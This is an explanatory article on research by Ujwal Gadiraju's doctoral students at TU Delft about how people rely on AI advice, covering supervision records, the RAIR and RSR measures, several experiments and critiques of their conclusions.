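# Ujwal Gadiraju's doctoral students at TU Delft and their research on human reliance on AI

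## The researchers, their supervisors and how reliance is measured

Ujwal Gadiraju is a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands who studies how people work with AI systems. Several doctoral researchers around him have studied how people decide whether to take an AI system's advice when some of it is wrong. Their experiments use tasks such as loan approval, medical diagnosis and trip planning.

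Such pairings usually aim for complementary team performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. But Gaole He (2025) writes in *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* that a person and an AI together often do worse than the AI by itself, and Sara Salimzadeh (2024) makes a similar observation in *Living in the Age of AI*. Gaole He attributes this largely to people following AI advice too often or too seldom. Telling those two failings apart takes some care, because a person who accepts a lot of advice may be right to do so.

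Gadiraju earned a master's degree at TU Delft in 2012 and a doctorate in computer science at the Leibniz University of Hannover, Germany, in 2017. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the L3S Research Center from 2017 to 2020. He then joined the Web Information Systems group at TU Delft, where he is an associate professor. According to TU Delft's page *Ujwal Gadiraju*, he co-leads the group's "Kappa" research line on crowd computing and human-centred AI.

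Crowd computing is research on how to get work and judgements from large numbers of people, usually online. Crowd workers earn small payments for small tasks, such as labelling the data that AI systems learn from or taking part in studies. In his earlier research, Gadiraju looked for ways to make crowdsourcing more effective and ran large experiments on how people and machines interact. This background is useful for studying how people respond to AI advice, since crowdsourcing platforms can supply the participants.

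Gadiraju and Jie Yang jointly lead the group's work on human-AI interaction. TU Delft lists Nava Tintarev as leader of the neighbouring work on user modelling and explainability. The two areas overlap and their researchers write papers together, so co-authorship is a poor guide to who supervised whom.

### Who supervised whom

A Dutch doctoral thesis lists its official supervisors, the promotor and the copromotor, in its opening pages. These pages are more reliable on supervision than the acknowledgements, where people write more loosely. Gaole He, for example, thanks both Gadiraju and Geert-Jan Houben as "my promotors", but the title page lists Houben as promotor and Gadiraju as copromotor.

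Gadiraju was copromotor of at least three theses. Sihang Qiu's *Conversational Crowdsourcing* (2021) is about chat-style interfaces for crowd workers. Salimzadeh followed in December 2024 with a thesis on how the task and the setting shape the decisions people make with AI, and He in October 2025 with one on how to promote appropriate reliance. Gadiraju's TU Delft page does not list his students, so there may be more.

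Tim Draws was not formally Gadiraju's student, but Gadiraju was a substantial collaborator. The promotors of Draws (2023), *Understanding Viewpoint Biases in Web Search Results*, were Houben and Tintarev, and Gadiraju has no official role in the thesis. But Draws thanks Gadiraju and Alessandro Bozzon for "guidance, feedback, and research contributions" and says both played key roles in the making of the thesis. Draws and Gadiraju also wrote three papers together in 2021, all of which have close counterparts among the thesis chapters.

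Two other Delft theses have links to Gadiraju, but he is not listed as an official supervisor of either. Agathe Balayn (2023), in *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems*, had Houben and Bozzon as promotors. Alisa Rieger (2024), in *Striving for Responsible Opinion Formation in Web Search on Debated Topics*, had Houben as promotor and M.S. Pera as copromotor. Gadiraju wrote a paper with Rieger, Draws and others, *Responsible Opinion Formation on Debated Topics in Web Search* (2024), and a chapter of Rieger's thesis has the same title. Balayn and Rieger were probably also members of Kappa, since He's acknowledgements greet an "Agathe" and an "Alisa" as members. But membership doesn't show that Gadiraju supervised them, since another doctoral candidate in the Kappa team lists Yang and Houben as supervisors on a TU Delft staff page.

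| Thesis | Defended | Promotor(s) | Copromotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu | 2021 | Geert-Jan Houben, Alessandro Bozzon | Ujwal Gadiraju |
| Balayn | 4 October 2023 | Geert-Jan Houben, Alessandro Bozzon | none |
| Draws | 13 December 2023 | Geert-Jan Houben, Nava Tintarev | none |
| Rieger | 8 November 2024 | Geert-Jan Houben | M.S. Pera |
| Salimzadeh | 3 December 2024 | Arie van Deursen | Ujwal Gadiraju |
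| He | 23 October 2025 | Geert-Jan Houben | Ujwal Gadiraju |

In early 2026, Shreyan Biswas was a doctoral candidate in the Web Information Systems group, supervised by Gadiraju, working on generative AI and how people interact with it.

### Trust and reliance

He distinguishes trusting an AI system from relying on it, though the two mean more or less the same thing in everyday speech. Trust is a person's subjective attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record, namely whether the person adopts the system's advice.

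Trust and reliance affect each other. Someone who trusts a system may follow it blindly, and someone who distrusts it may refuse to use it at all. But measuring one is not enough to infer the other. He describes two ways a person might rely on a system without trusting it. The person may think the system is more capable than they are in a particular situation, or may want to avoid responsibility for the decision, for instance when it involves a moral dilemma. The first example is debatable, since believing that a system is better than oneself at a task looks a lot like trusting it. Avoiding responsibility is a clearer example, because a person can think poorly of a system and still be glad to have something else to blame.

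A new kind of explanation may make participants report more trust without improving their decisions, or even changing them. Reliance is more directly connected to results, because the final decision is either right or wrong.

Calibrated trust is still a goal in its own right for He. Trust calibration means bringing a person's trust into line with how trustworthy the system is. People can trust a system too little or too much. Some show algorithm aversion, a bias against an algorithm relative to a human adviser, while others show algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's advice over a human's.

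Gaole He's goal is appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the AI when it is right and don't follow it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. He also words the goal slightly differently, saying that people should follow the AI when it is more accurate than they are. The same person can meet one of these standards and fail the other, as the example below shows.

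### Two answers to every question

A participant in an experiment who sees the AI's advice and then gives the same answer as the AI might have given that answer anyway. To find out whether the advice changed anything, researchers need to know what the participant thought before seeing it.

The two-stage decision is a simple way to measure reliance. The participant first answers without any advice, then sees the AI's advice, along with any explanation or evidence, and gives a final answer. He uses this procedure, which was already common in the field, for every task that consists of a single decision.

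The participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Four of them are useful for measuring reliance, because in those four the participant's first answer disagrees with the AI's advice. The table lists all eight, with counts from an invented session in which one participant judges 20 loan applications.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name of the pattern | Cases |
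|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive AI reliance | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Negative self-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Positive self-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative AI reliance | 1 |
| Right | Right | Right | None | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | None | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None | 0 |

Two measures come out of this. Relative positive AI reliance, or RAIR, covers the cases in which the participant was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the participant ended up right:

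RAIR = positive AI reliance / (positive AI reliance + negative self-reliance)

Relative positive self-reliance, or RSR, covers the cases in which the participant was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the participant stayed right:

RSR = positive self-reliance / (positive self-reliance + negative AI reliance)

In the invented session, the participant's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right in 6 cases. The participant switches to the right answer in 3 of them, so RAIR is 3/6, or 0.5. In 4 other cases, the participant's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. The participant keeps the right answer in 3 of them, so RSR is 3/4, or 0.75.

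A low RAIR is a sign of under-reliance, because the person rejected good advice. A low RSR is a sign of over-reliance, because the person started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. The participant here resists bad advice fairly well but rejects half of the good advice. A simpler measure, such as the number of times the participant switched (4 of the 10 disagreements), would not show whether they switched too often or too rarely.

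This participant switches half the time when the AI is right and a quarter of the time when it is wrong, which suggests at least some ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would tend towards 0.5 on both measures. In general, if RAIR and RSR add up to more than 1, the person is more likely to switch when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

None of this began in Delft. He took the scheme from earlier research, most likely that of Max Schemmer and colleagues in Germany.

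### What the two numbers leave out

RAIR and RSR exclude every case in which the person and the AI are both right or both wrong at the start. This is often harmless, since there is usually nothing to fix when both are right. But the invented session also has 2 cases where both are wrong, and the participant leaves the mistake in place after seeing the AI agree. A participant could get every such case wrong and still score a perfect 1 on both measures. These cases may be among the more worrying ones in real life, because agreement can look like confirmation.

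The scheme is also a little rough when a question has more than two possible answers. If the person and the AI choose different wrong answers, the scheme counts the case as "confirmation" because both are wrong, even though they disagree and the person's next move would give some evidence about reliance.

The two numbers also don't determine how well the person does overall. The participant in the example starts with 12 right answers out of 20, and the AI has 14. After seeing the advice, the participant also has 14, which is better than working alone but no better than the AI, so the pair has not reached complementary team performance. Someone with the same first answers who adopts the AI's advice every time also finishes with 14, despite using the AI very differently, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. A person who took all the good advice and rejected all the bad would get 18, the most anyone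 can get here by choosing between their own answers and the AI's.

Always following the AI is broadly appropriate if the test is whether the AI is more accurate than the person, since it gets 14 right against the person's 12. It fails the stricter test of whether the person rejects wrong advice, and results in an RSR of 0, the lowest possible score. RAIR and RSR are based on the stricter test. Both are scored by how each decision turned out, although the participant had no way to look up the right answer at the time. A low RSR therefore does not by itself show that someone was careless, because there may have been nothing on the screen to help them spot the error.

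Each measure can also be statistically unstable because it uses only part of the data, sometimes a small part. In the example, RSR depends on 4 cases, so one different decision would change it by 0.25. A participant who never gets wrong advice after a correct first answer has no RSR, because the formula would divide by zero. Averages over many participants are more stable, but one person's score after a short session deserves little weight.

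Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion may also affect what they do. Outside an experiment, people often see the suggestion before forming any view. Someone who has just committed to an answer might defend it more stubbornly, or might have thought harder about the problem than they otherwise would. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without that first answer, but its possible effects are a reason for caution in applying the exact figures to ordinary use.

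Even with these gaps, the two measures are clearly better than asking people how much they trust an AI or counting how often they agree with it. He uses them in five chapters of the thesis to examine whether changes in people's beliefs about the AI, or in its explanations, lead to over-reliance or under-reliance.

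## How beliefs about competence and AI explanations change reliance

People might reject good advice from an AI system because a figure such as "75% accurate" means little to them. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this idea with loan applications in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. Each of 281 participants judged ten applicants from facts such as income and credit history, first alone and then with the AI's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with an analogy comparing the AI's reliability to the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca covid vaccine.

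The participants could have benefited from the AI's advice. In a pilot study, 20 people working without AI got 43% of the cases right, while the AI was right in 7 of the 10 cases.

Neither the figure nor the analogies had a statistically significant effect on reliance. But people who saw an analogy made worse decisions, getting 48% right, compared with 54% for those who saw only the advice and 55% for those who saw the figure without an analogy. Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well felt they understood the system better, but didn't rely on it any differently. Of the 57 people who commented negatively on the analogy, 14 thought the percentage was clear enough by itself.

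In a follow-up study, 248 new participants each saw all three analogies and relied on the AI about equally with each. They knew far more about weather forecasts than about French trains, so familiarity doesn't seem to matter much. But everyone saw an analogy, so the study couldn't test whether analogies are better than none.

He and colleagues suspected that people overrated their own skill at judging loans and so gave the AI too little weight. They also thought the analogies might have reminded people that the AI could fail. The first explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not ask participants how well they thought they had done.

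The errors don't clearly support it either. About half of the wrong final decisions came from rejecting right advice and half from agreeing with wrong advice. The AI was wrong in only 3 cases out of 10, so participants must have agreed with roughly 80% of its wrong advice and only about 66% of its right advice. Overconfidence could explain why they rejected so much good advice, but not why they accepted so much bad advice. A simpler explanation is that the cases that misled the AI also misled the participants.

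The accuracy figure may also have been too low to increase reliance. Yin and colleagues had earlier found that a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% increased reliance somewhat, while 60% or 70% made no difference.

### People who overrate themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) did ask people to judge their own performance. They studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how well they do it. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described the effect in 1999 and argued that unskilled people both perform badly and lack the skill to notice.

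The 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short arguments, such as which of four statements would most strengthen a physician's claim about ulcers. They answered two sets of six questions, with four more in between. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. Someone who guessed five but got three right overestimated by two.

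On the first set, 101 people overestimated themselves. They switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged themselves accurately. They also took less of the AI's good advice (a RAIR of 0.27 against 0.58) and got fewer final answers right (45% against 61%). People who underestimated themselves did best, with 72% right, compared with 67% for the AI.

He and colleagues concluded that people who overestimate their own ability reject advice that would help them. If so, showing them their mistakes might fix the problem. The researchers therefore gave about half the participants a tutorial on the four middle questions. For each question, it gave the right answer and the reasoning behind it, and explained the participant's mistake if they had made one. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

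The tutorial seemed to make people better judges of themselves. Among the 87 tutored participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. What happened to their decisions was less encouraging:

| Measure | Overestimators, before | Overestimators, after | Underestimators, before | Underestimators, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
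| Switched to the AI when they disagreed | 31% | 36% | 47% | 48% |
| RAIR | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

The 50 overestimators improved slightly, but the gains did not meet the study's significance threshold, which was strict because it was testing several hypotheses. The 37 underestimators got significantly worse on every measure in the table except switching. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made some of them overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them less willing to rely on it.

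Neither suggestion fits the table very well. If the underestimators had become overconfident or lost faith in the AI, they should have kept their own answers more often, but they switched as often as before. They were also much more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, which is why their RSR fell so far.

Half of the participants also saw the AI's advice with key phrases highlighted as an explanation. The highlights had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy.

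### How much of this is luck?

Critics often object that part of the Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. A score on six questions depends partly on luck, and people who were unusually lucky or unlucky tend to score closer to the average next time.

Three people with the same ability might all expect to get four questions right, then score two, four and six. The first would look like an overestimator and the last like an underestimator, even though all three have the same opinion of themselves. The low scorer would also seem to have poor self-knowledge, as the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts.

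Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect this explains. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) describes a test that measured skill with one block of questions and errors in self-assessment with another. The usual pattern still appeared, but differences in performance accounted for nearly all of it, and differences in self-insight for almost none. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, pay particular attention to the ends of the scale, since someone who scores zero can't underestimate their score. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) reports a largely negative result for creativity.

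According to *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* (2020), dozens of studies have replicated Kruger and Dunning's basic finding, and two of their original experiments, along with later research, count against the regression explanation.

The Delft study does little to answer the objection, because it used the same six answers to decide who had overestimated themselves and to measure how they relied on the AI. In the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, 46 of 63 had overestimated themselves, compared with 7 of 63 in the highest-scoring quarter. But this comparison used the same six answers again, so luck could produce much of that gap too.

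Another problem, specific to studies of AI advice, is that participants estimated how many of their *final* answers were right, after they had seen the advice. Suppose two people both expect to get four right. One accepts the AI's good advice and gets four. The other rejects it and gets two, and so counts as an overestimator. Here under-reliance caused the overestimate, whereas the study's explanation is that overestimation causes under-reliance.

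Regression to the mean could also explain the tutorial results. The overestimators' low scores rose and the underestimators' high scores fell, until the two groups were only four percentage points apart. The before-and-after comparisons included only people who took the tutorial, so they can't separate its effect from chance. When He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference in reliance or accuracy on the second set. They suggest that the tutorial's good and bad effects cancelled out. That's possible, but a tutorial with no effect on reliance would produce the same results.

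The study also found that overestimators whose self-assessment fell more tended to improve more in accuracy, with a strong correlation of −0.77. Part of this correlation follows from how the study defines self-assessment, which is a person's estimate minus their actual score. A higher score therefore lowers self-assessment even if the estimate stays the same.

A fairer test would sort the people who had no tutorial by their first six answers and measure their reliance on the AI in the last six. Overconfidence could plausibly cause under-reliance, but this study is weak evidence that it does.

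### Practising on the AI's mistakes

Another approach is to change what people believe about the AI. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The AI classified each review and highlighted the ten words that had most influenced its classification. Participants saw two sets of ten reviews, and the AI was right on eight in each set.

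Between the sets, three groups practised "debugging" the AI on eight other reviews. They corrected highlights that seemed misleading, marked the AI's verdict as right or wrong, and then found out what they had missed. One group saw the AI's best performance first, another saw its worst first, and the third saw the reviews in random order. A control group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback.

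The researchers hoped people would learn when to trust the AI, but accuracy in the debugging groups fell significantly, from 67% to 63%. Participants also switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%, and their RAIR fell from 0.38 to 0.30, but neither of these changes was significant.

He and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression caused the decline. In the group that saw the AI's worst cases first, RAIR fell from 0.43 to 0.29. After debugging, 14 people in the best-first group matched or beat the AI's 80% accuracy without simply copying it, compared with 9 in each of the other debugging groups and 11 in the control group. The differences are small, and the study found no significant effect of order. It also found no significant difference between the debugging groups and the control group, so debugging may not have caused the decline. Participants may just have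 been tired, since the study took them 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30.

The practice reviews may also have led people to trust the AI too little. The AI was wrong on half of them but on only a fifth of the reviews in the main sets, so someone who took the practice as a fair sample would have underestimated its accuracy.

Participants underrated the AI even before the practice. After the first set, they thought on average that it had been right on about 5.8 reviews out of 10, when it had been right on 8. They thought they had got about 6.6 right themselves with its help, which was close to the truth. *Knowing About Knowing* was about a different mistake, and a tutorial on people's own errors would not obviously fix this one.

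Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that accuracy can rise just because people follow an AI more often. Even a rise in accuracy would therefore not have shown that people had learned to spot the AI's mistakes.

### Explanations that sound right

The last two studies changed the explanations that came with the advice. An AI that diagnoses disease can name the medical features behind its diagnosis, but most people don't know what those features mean. In *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this with analogies. In their opening example, a certain pattern of glands is a sure sign of prostate cancer, just as a horn is a sure sign of a unicorn.

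The researchers first collected 600 analogies from 100 crowd workers and asked experts to rate their quality. They then gave 280 non-experts a skin cancer detection task with an imperfect AI. The study had five conditions with different kinds of explanation, including one where people could ask for an analogy.

The full analogies did not significantly improve people's understanding of the AI or their reliance on it, and may even have made reliance worse. The plain medical statement without the analogy reduced under-reliance but led to over-reliance. Participants' comments suggested that good analogies could help, especially if they matched a person's experience, and He and colleagues recommend personalising them. That's worth trying, but comments are weak evidence that people would decide better. In the first loan study, a familiar analogy made people feel they understood the system, but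 their decisions didn't improve.

One likely reason is that the unicorn analogy shows a patient how strongly the gland pattern points to cancer if the pattern is there, but doesn't help anyone check whether the AI has read the image correctly.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju returned to loan approval with 306 participants and a much richer set of explanations. People could see which facts about an applicant had mattered most and how each fact usually affected the AI's predictions. They could also find the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, test changes to the applicant's details, or follow the steps of a decision tree. Some participants explored these explanations on a dashboard, while others got them through a conversation by choosing from prepared questions. In another version, people could ask questions in their own words and a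 language model wrote the replies.

The conversational interface gave people a somewhat better understanding of the AI than the dashboard did, and they trusted it more. But people over-relied on the AI with both interfaces, and the language model made this worse. In the first loan study, by contrast, He and colleagues were worried about under-reliance. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so explanations may not account for all of the change.

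Gaole He and colleagues think the cause may be the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works better than they do. Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Chromik and colleagues had already found a similar gap between how well people thought they understood explanations of AI systems and how well they did. In his thesis, he suggests that analogies can create the same illusion.

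Suppose, for example, that an AI recommends approving a loan and explains that the applicant's high income and good credit history mattered most. Those are sensible factors, so the user feels reassured. But the explanation would look just as sensible if the AI had given too little weight to the size of the loan. The AI can neatly describe how it reached its verdict whether the verdict is right or wrong. A user who learns more about the AI's reasoning may therefore become more confident in the AI without getting any better at spotting its errors.

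A language model can make the same information easier to read and more convincing without adding any evidence about the applicant. Newer models write more fluently than those available when the paper came out in March 2025, which could strengthen the effect. He and colleagues offer the illusion as a possible cause, and a direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask people how well they understand the AI before and after having them predict its verdict on new applicants. If the illusion is the cause, the people whose confidence most exceeds their ability to predict the AI should also accept the most wrong advice.

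## How methods and ideas moved into and out of the group

Gadiraju studied how well people judge their own ability before he applied the question to AI advice. In his crowdsourcing research, he gave workers logical reasoning tasks of varying difficulty and proposed using their self-assessments to help choose who should do a job. *Knowing About Knowing*, the study of people who overrate themselves, examined the same question with a similar task and added an AI adviser. The tutorial he and his colleagues used also had a precedent in Kruger and Dunning's finding that training people in a skill made them less likely to overestimate themselves.

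This is the clearest case of an idea passing from crowd work into the group's research on reliance. The theses of Qiu and Draws are more loosely connected to it, and neither is about reliance on AI advice.

### Paid tasks in a chat window

Crowd workers often do long batches of nearly identical tasks, and many get bored or tired and quit. Qiu tried replacing the usual web form with a chat, in which a program presents the tasks as messages and the worker replies. Qiu also built TickTalkTurk, a web application for putting these chat-based tasks on popular crowdsourcing platforms.

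Workers took about as long to complete tasks through the chat as through web forms, and the quality of their work was similar, but they stayed longer and felt more engaged. For one of the experiments behind the thesis, Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon tested chat agents with different conversational styles on 800 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They concluded in *Improving Worker Engagement Through Conversational Microtask Crowdsourcing* (2020) that chat can engage workers and that a suitable style has the potential to engage them further. Gadiraju's affiliation on the paper was still the university in Hannover, so he was working with the Delft researchers before he moved there.

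Qiu also used chat as a research tool. Conversational interfaces showed some potential to help people remember information they had looked up. A survey conducted through chat linked crowd workers' health to their physical and social working conditions.

Engagement helps people who would otherwise be bored, but it's less clear whether it helps people taking advice, because a pleasant conversation might keep them attentive or make them less critical. When He and colleagues designed their study of conversational explanations, they cited earlier evidence that people trust a system more through a conversational interface than through an ordinary web interface. They predicted that chat would improve understanding, trust and appropriate reliance, but only understanding and trust improved.

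Ji-Youn Jung, a student of Qiu's, may have brought the crowd work closer to the question of trust. Qiu thanks Jung in the acknowledgements, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) cites a study that apparently the same Jung wrote with colleagues. The study found that whether a chat agent was presented with a human or non-human metaphor affected crowd workers' engagement and their trust in the agent.

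### Biases in labels and in search results

Draws studied web searches on debated topics, such as whether schools should require uniforms. To measure whether a page of search results favours one side, researchers need to know which side each result takes, so they often pay crowd workers to label the results. But the workers have their own biases, and someone who likes school uniforms might read a neutral article as supportive.

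Draws, Gadiraju and colleagues wrote a checklist of 12 cognitive biases for researchers to consider when they design a crowdsourcing task. Draws tried it on a viewpoint-labelling task and used it to review published crowdsourcing studies. A checklist like this can help a researcher notice a problem, but it can't measure how much the problem has distorted their data.

Experiments on AI advice need the same care because they also depend on crowd workers. Biswas and colleagues, for example, gave participants a tutorial before each task because some might already have been more familiar with it than others.

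Draws and Gadiraju also studied the "search engine manipulation effect", in which people adopt the view that the highest-ranked results favour. They ran an experiment with biased rankings to find out why this happens, and tentatively concluded that people adopt the majority view among the results they read. If so, the ranking matters mostly because it affects which results people read.

A search ranking is a little like AI advice, since in both cases a machine influences what a person thinks. But the group's measures of reliance, such as RAIR and RSR, compare decisions with a right answer, so they would not work for a topic like school uniforms, where there is no agreed right answer.

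### Master's students as co-authors

Three master's students, Lucie Kuiper, Abri Bharos and Nilay Aishwarya, each co-authored one of the reliance studies. *Knowing About Knowing* was based on Kuiper's thesis, *Knowing Better Than the AI* (2022). In the thesis preface, Kuiper thanks Gadiraju for proposing the idea and Gaole He, the daily supervisor, for weekly meetings.

Kuiper defended the thesis on 30 November 2022, and the paper was public by January 2023, with He as first author and Kuiper as second. The thesis already contained the paper's experiment and main results. In Kuiper's subtitle, the Dunning-Kruger effect "shapes" reliance, while the paper's subtitle is worded a little more cautiously, with an illusion of competence that "can hinder" it.

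The debugging study took much longer to come out. Bharos graduated in December 2022 after nine months of work, and the paper appeared in 2024 under the same title as the thesis. Bharos's thesis also found that people's confidence in their decisions depended partly on the AI. In the published version, He and colleagues report that people became clearly less confident when the AI disagreed with their first answer, and that they may feel surer after switching to the AI's answer than after keeping their own. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that people will use their confidence to decide when to overrule the AI, because the AI's advice has already changed that confidence.

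The published debugging paper also builds on Kuiper's study. Gaole He and colleagues suggest that people who overrate themselves or underrate the AI can wrongly think they are better than it, and so reject good advice. That's plausible, but the two studies shared supervisors and measures, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Collaborators and neighbours

Some of the group's ideas came from outside it. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman worked on the loan study that used analogies to explain an accuracy figure. Max Schemmer, whose team introduced RAIR and RSR, later wrote with He, Gadiraju, Patrick Hemmer and Michael Vössing about measuring reliance. Gianluca Demartini joined He and Gadiraju for a study of AI agents, which plan and carry out a task in several steps.

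TU Delft has a separate group, Interactive Intelligence, where Catholijn Jonker and Myrthe Tielman study appropriate *trust*. They supervised Mehrotra's 2024 thesis, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*. The two groups know each other's work, since Tielman sat on Kuiper's thesis committee and another member of Interactive Intelligence sat on Bharos's.

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) note that researchers often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. Someone could have well-calibrated trust in a system and still follow its advice when that advice is wrong.

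Mehrotra and colleagues also describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. The Delft loan study had a similar result almost thirty years later.

### What other researchers took from the work

A citation is weak evidence of influence. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of AI support for industrial tasks, cites an experiment by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju as one of four sources for the claim that people over-rely on AI more when tasks are harder. But the study measures only how willing people say they are to rely on the system, so it doesn't test the claim.

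Raees and Papangelis (2026), two researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Their review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22. Gadiraju and He co-authored five of them, more than anyone else. The table shows how many of the 22 studies used each measure, according to the review.

| Measure | All 22 studies | Gadiraju and He's five |
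|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 10 | 5 |
| RSR | 9 | 5 |
| Accuracy when the person and the AI first disagreed | 5 | 4 |
| Trust in Automation questionnaire | 5 | 5 |
| Separate over-reliance rate | 13 | 0 |
| Separate under-reliance rate | 8 | 0 |

The Delft researchers have used RAIR and RSR more than anyone else. Of the other four studies that report RSR, Schemmer led two, and two of Schemmer's co-authors worked on a third. So among the studies in the review, the measures had not spread far beyond these two teams.

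Most researchers elsewhere calculate over-reliance and under-reliance rates instead, which makes it harder to compare their results with Delft's. A third scheme, by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, names all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, including those that RAIR and RSR leave out. Only two of the 22 studies use it.

Raees and Papangelis make some of the Delft results sound firmer than they are. They cite the debugging study and *Knowing About Knowing* when they list "poor impression" and "self assessment" among the factors that make reliance less appropriate, but neither study showed that these factors caused the less appropriate reliance.

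In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, the independent researcher Koch (2026) uses the Delft study *Knowing About Knowing* to discuss whether AI makes the Dunning-Kruger effect worse. Koch thinks that AI can improve people's work without making them better at judging their own ability, and that they can then rely on it too much or too little. Koch cites the Delft study as evidence that people can rely on AI too little.

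Koch's main evidence is a pair of experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants. People solved reasoning problems like those in the US law school admission test, some of them with help from a language model. The help raised scores by about 3 points in the first experiment, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The Dunning-Kruger effect predicts that the weakest performers will overestimate themselves much more than the strongest, but with the model's help they no longer did.

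In the Delft study, by contrast, overestimation was far more common among the weakest performers, even though everyone had AI advice. One possible reason is that the Delft participants had to answer on their own before getting a single suggestion. People who can hand more of the work to a language model may end up with similar scores and confidence, whatever their ability. The contrast suggests that the pattern depends on how people use the AI. It doesn't refute the Delft study, which Fernandes and colleagues weren't trying to replicate.

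The agent study with Demartini influenced work on how people can check what an AI agent has done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that involving people in an agent's planning doesn't support appropriate trust. The team, from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, ran three studies with 12 participants each, using a web-browsing agent.

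In one study, participants used one of three kinds of summary to judge whether an AI agent had answered a question correctly. They found the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's process. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

The researchers then designed a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had too few participants for precise estimates, but their results closely resemble those of the Delft study of conversational explanations, which a different team conducted with a different kind of AI. In both studies, a sensible account of how the AI reached its answer could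 reassure people when the answer was wrong.

### New questions in 2026

Gadiraju has called effective decision-making with AI a "Sisyphean task", after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill for ever. He used the phrase in the title of a talk at Microsoft Research, *Effective Human-AI Decision-Making or Everyone*, and in one at TU Delft in March 2023. In the Delft talk, *The How, What, and Why of Effective Human-AI Decision Making*, Gadiraju (2023) argued that it's hard to tell whether a particular piece of AI advice is right, especially without feedback. He added that a general accuracy figure may not help much, because an AI can do worse on cases unlike the ones used to test it. The talk's summary makes these points in almost the same words as the abstract of Bharos's thesis, so ideas also moved from the student projects into Gadiraju's public account of the field.

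One of the group's 2026 papers is about whether experiments give participants enough reason to try. A crowd worker who approves a bad loan in a study loses nothing if the fictional borrower defaults. If workers are paid a flat fee, the easiest way to earn more per hour is to accept the AI's advice and move on. Some of the over-reliance that researchers observe could therefore be a sensible response to how they pay participants.

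In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of decision-making with AI that had used crowd workers. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, but only 47 also mentioned a bonus. Researchers usually didn't explain how they had chosen the amount. Kaur and colleagues offer a procedure for designing payments, a template for reporting them and a public collection of examples. They searched for studies only up to November 2023, so practice may have improved since. The review also can't show how much different payments would change reliance. That would take experiments that vary only the pay.

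In the group's other 2026 paper, much of the pay did depend on performance. Shreyan Biswas and Gadiraju, working with Alexander Erlei of the University of Göttingen, paid participants £2.25 plus a bonus of up to £3. They studied what happens when people use the same AI for several kinds of task, as they do with a chatbot. The paper draws heavily on behavioural economics.

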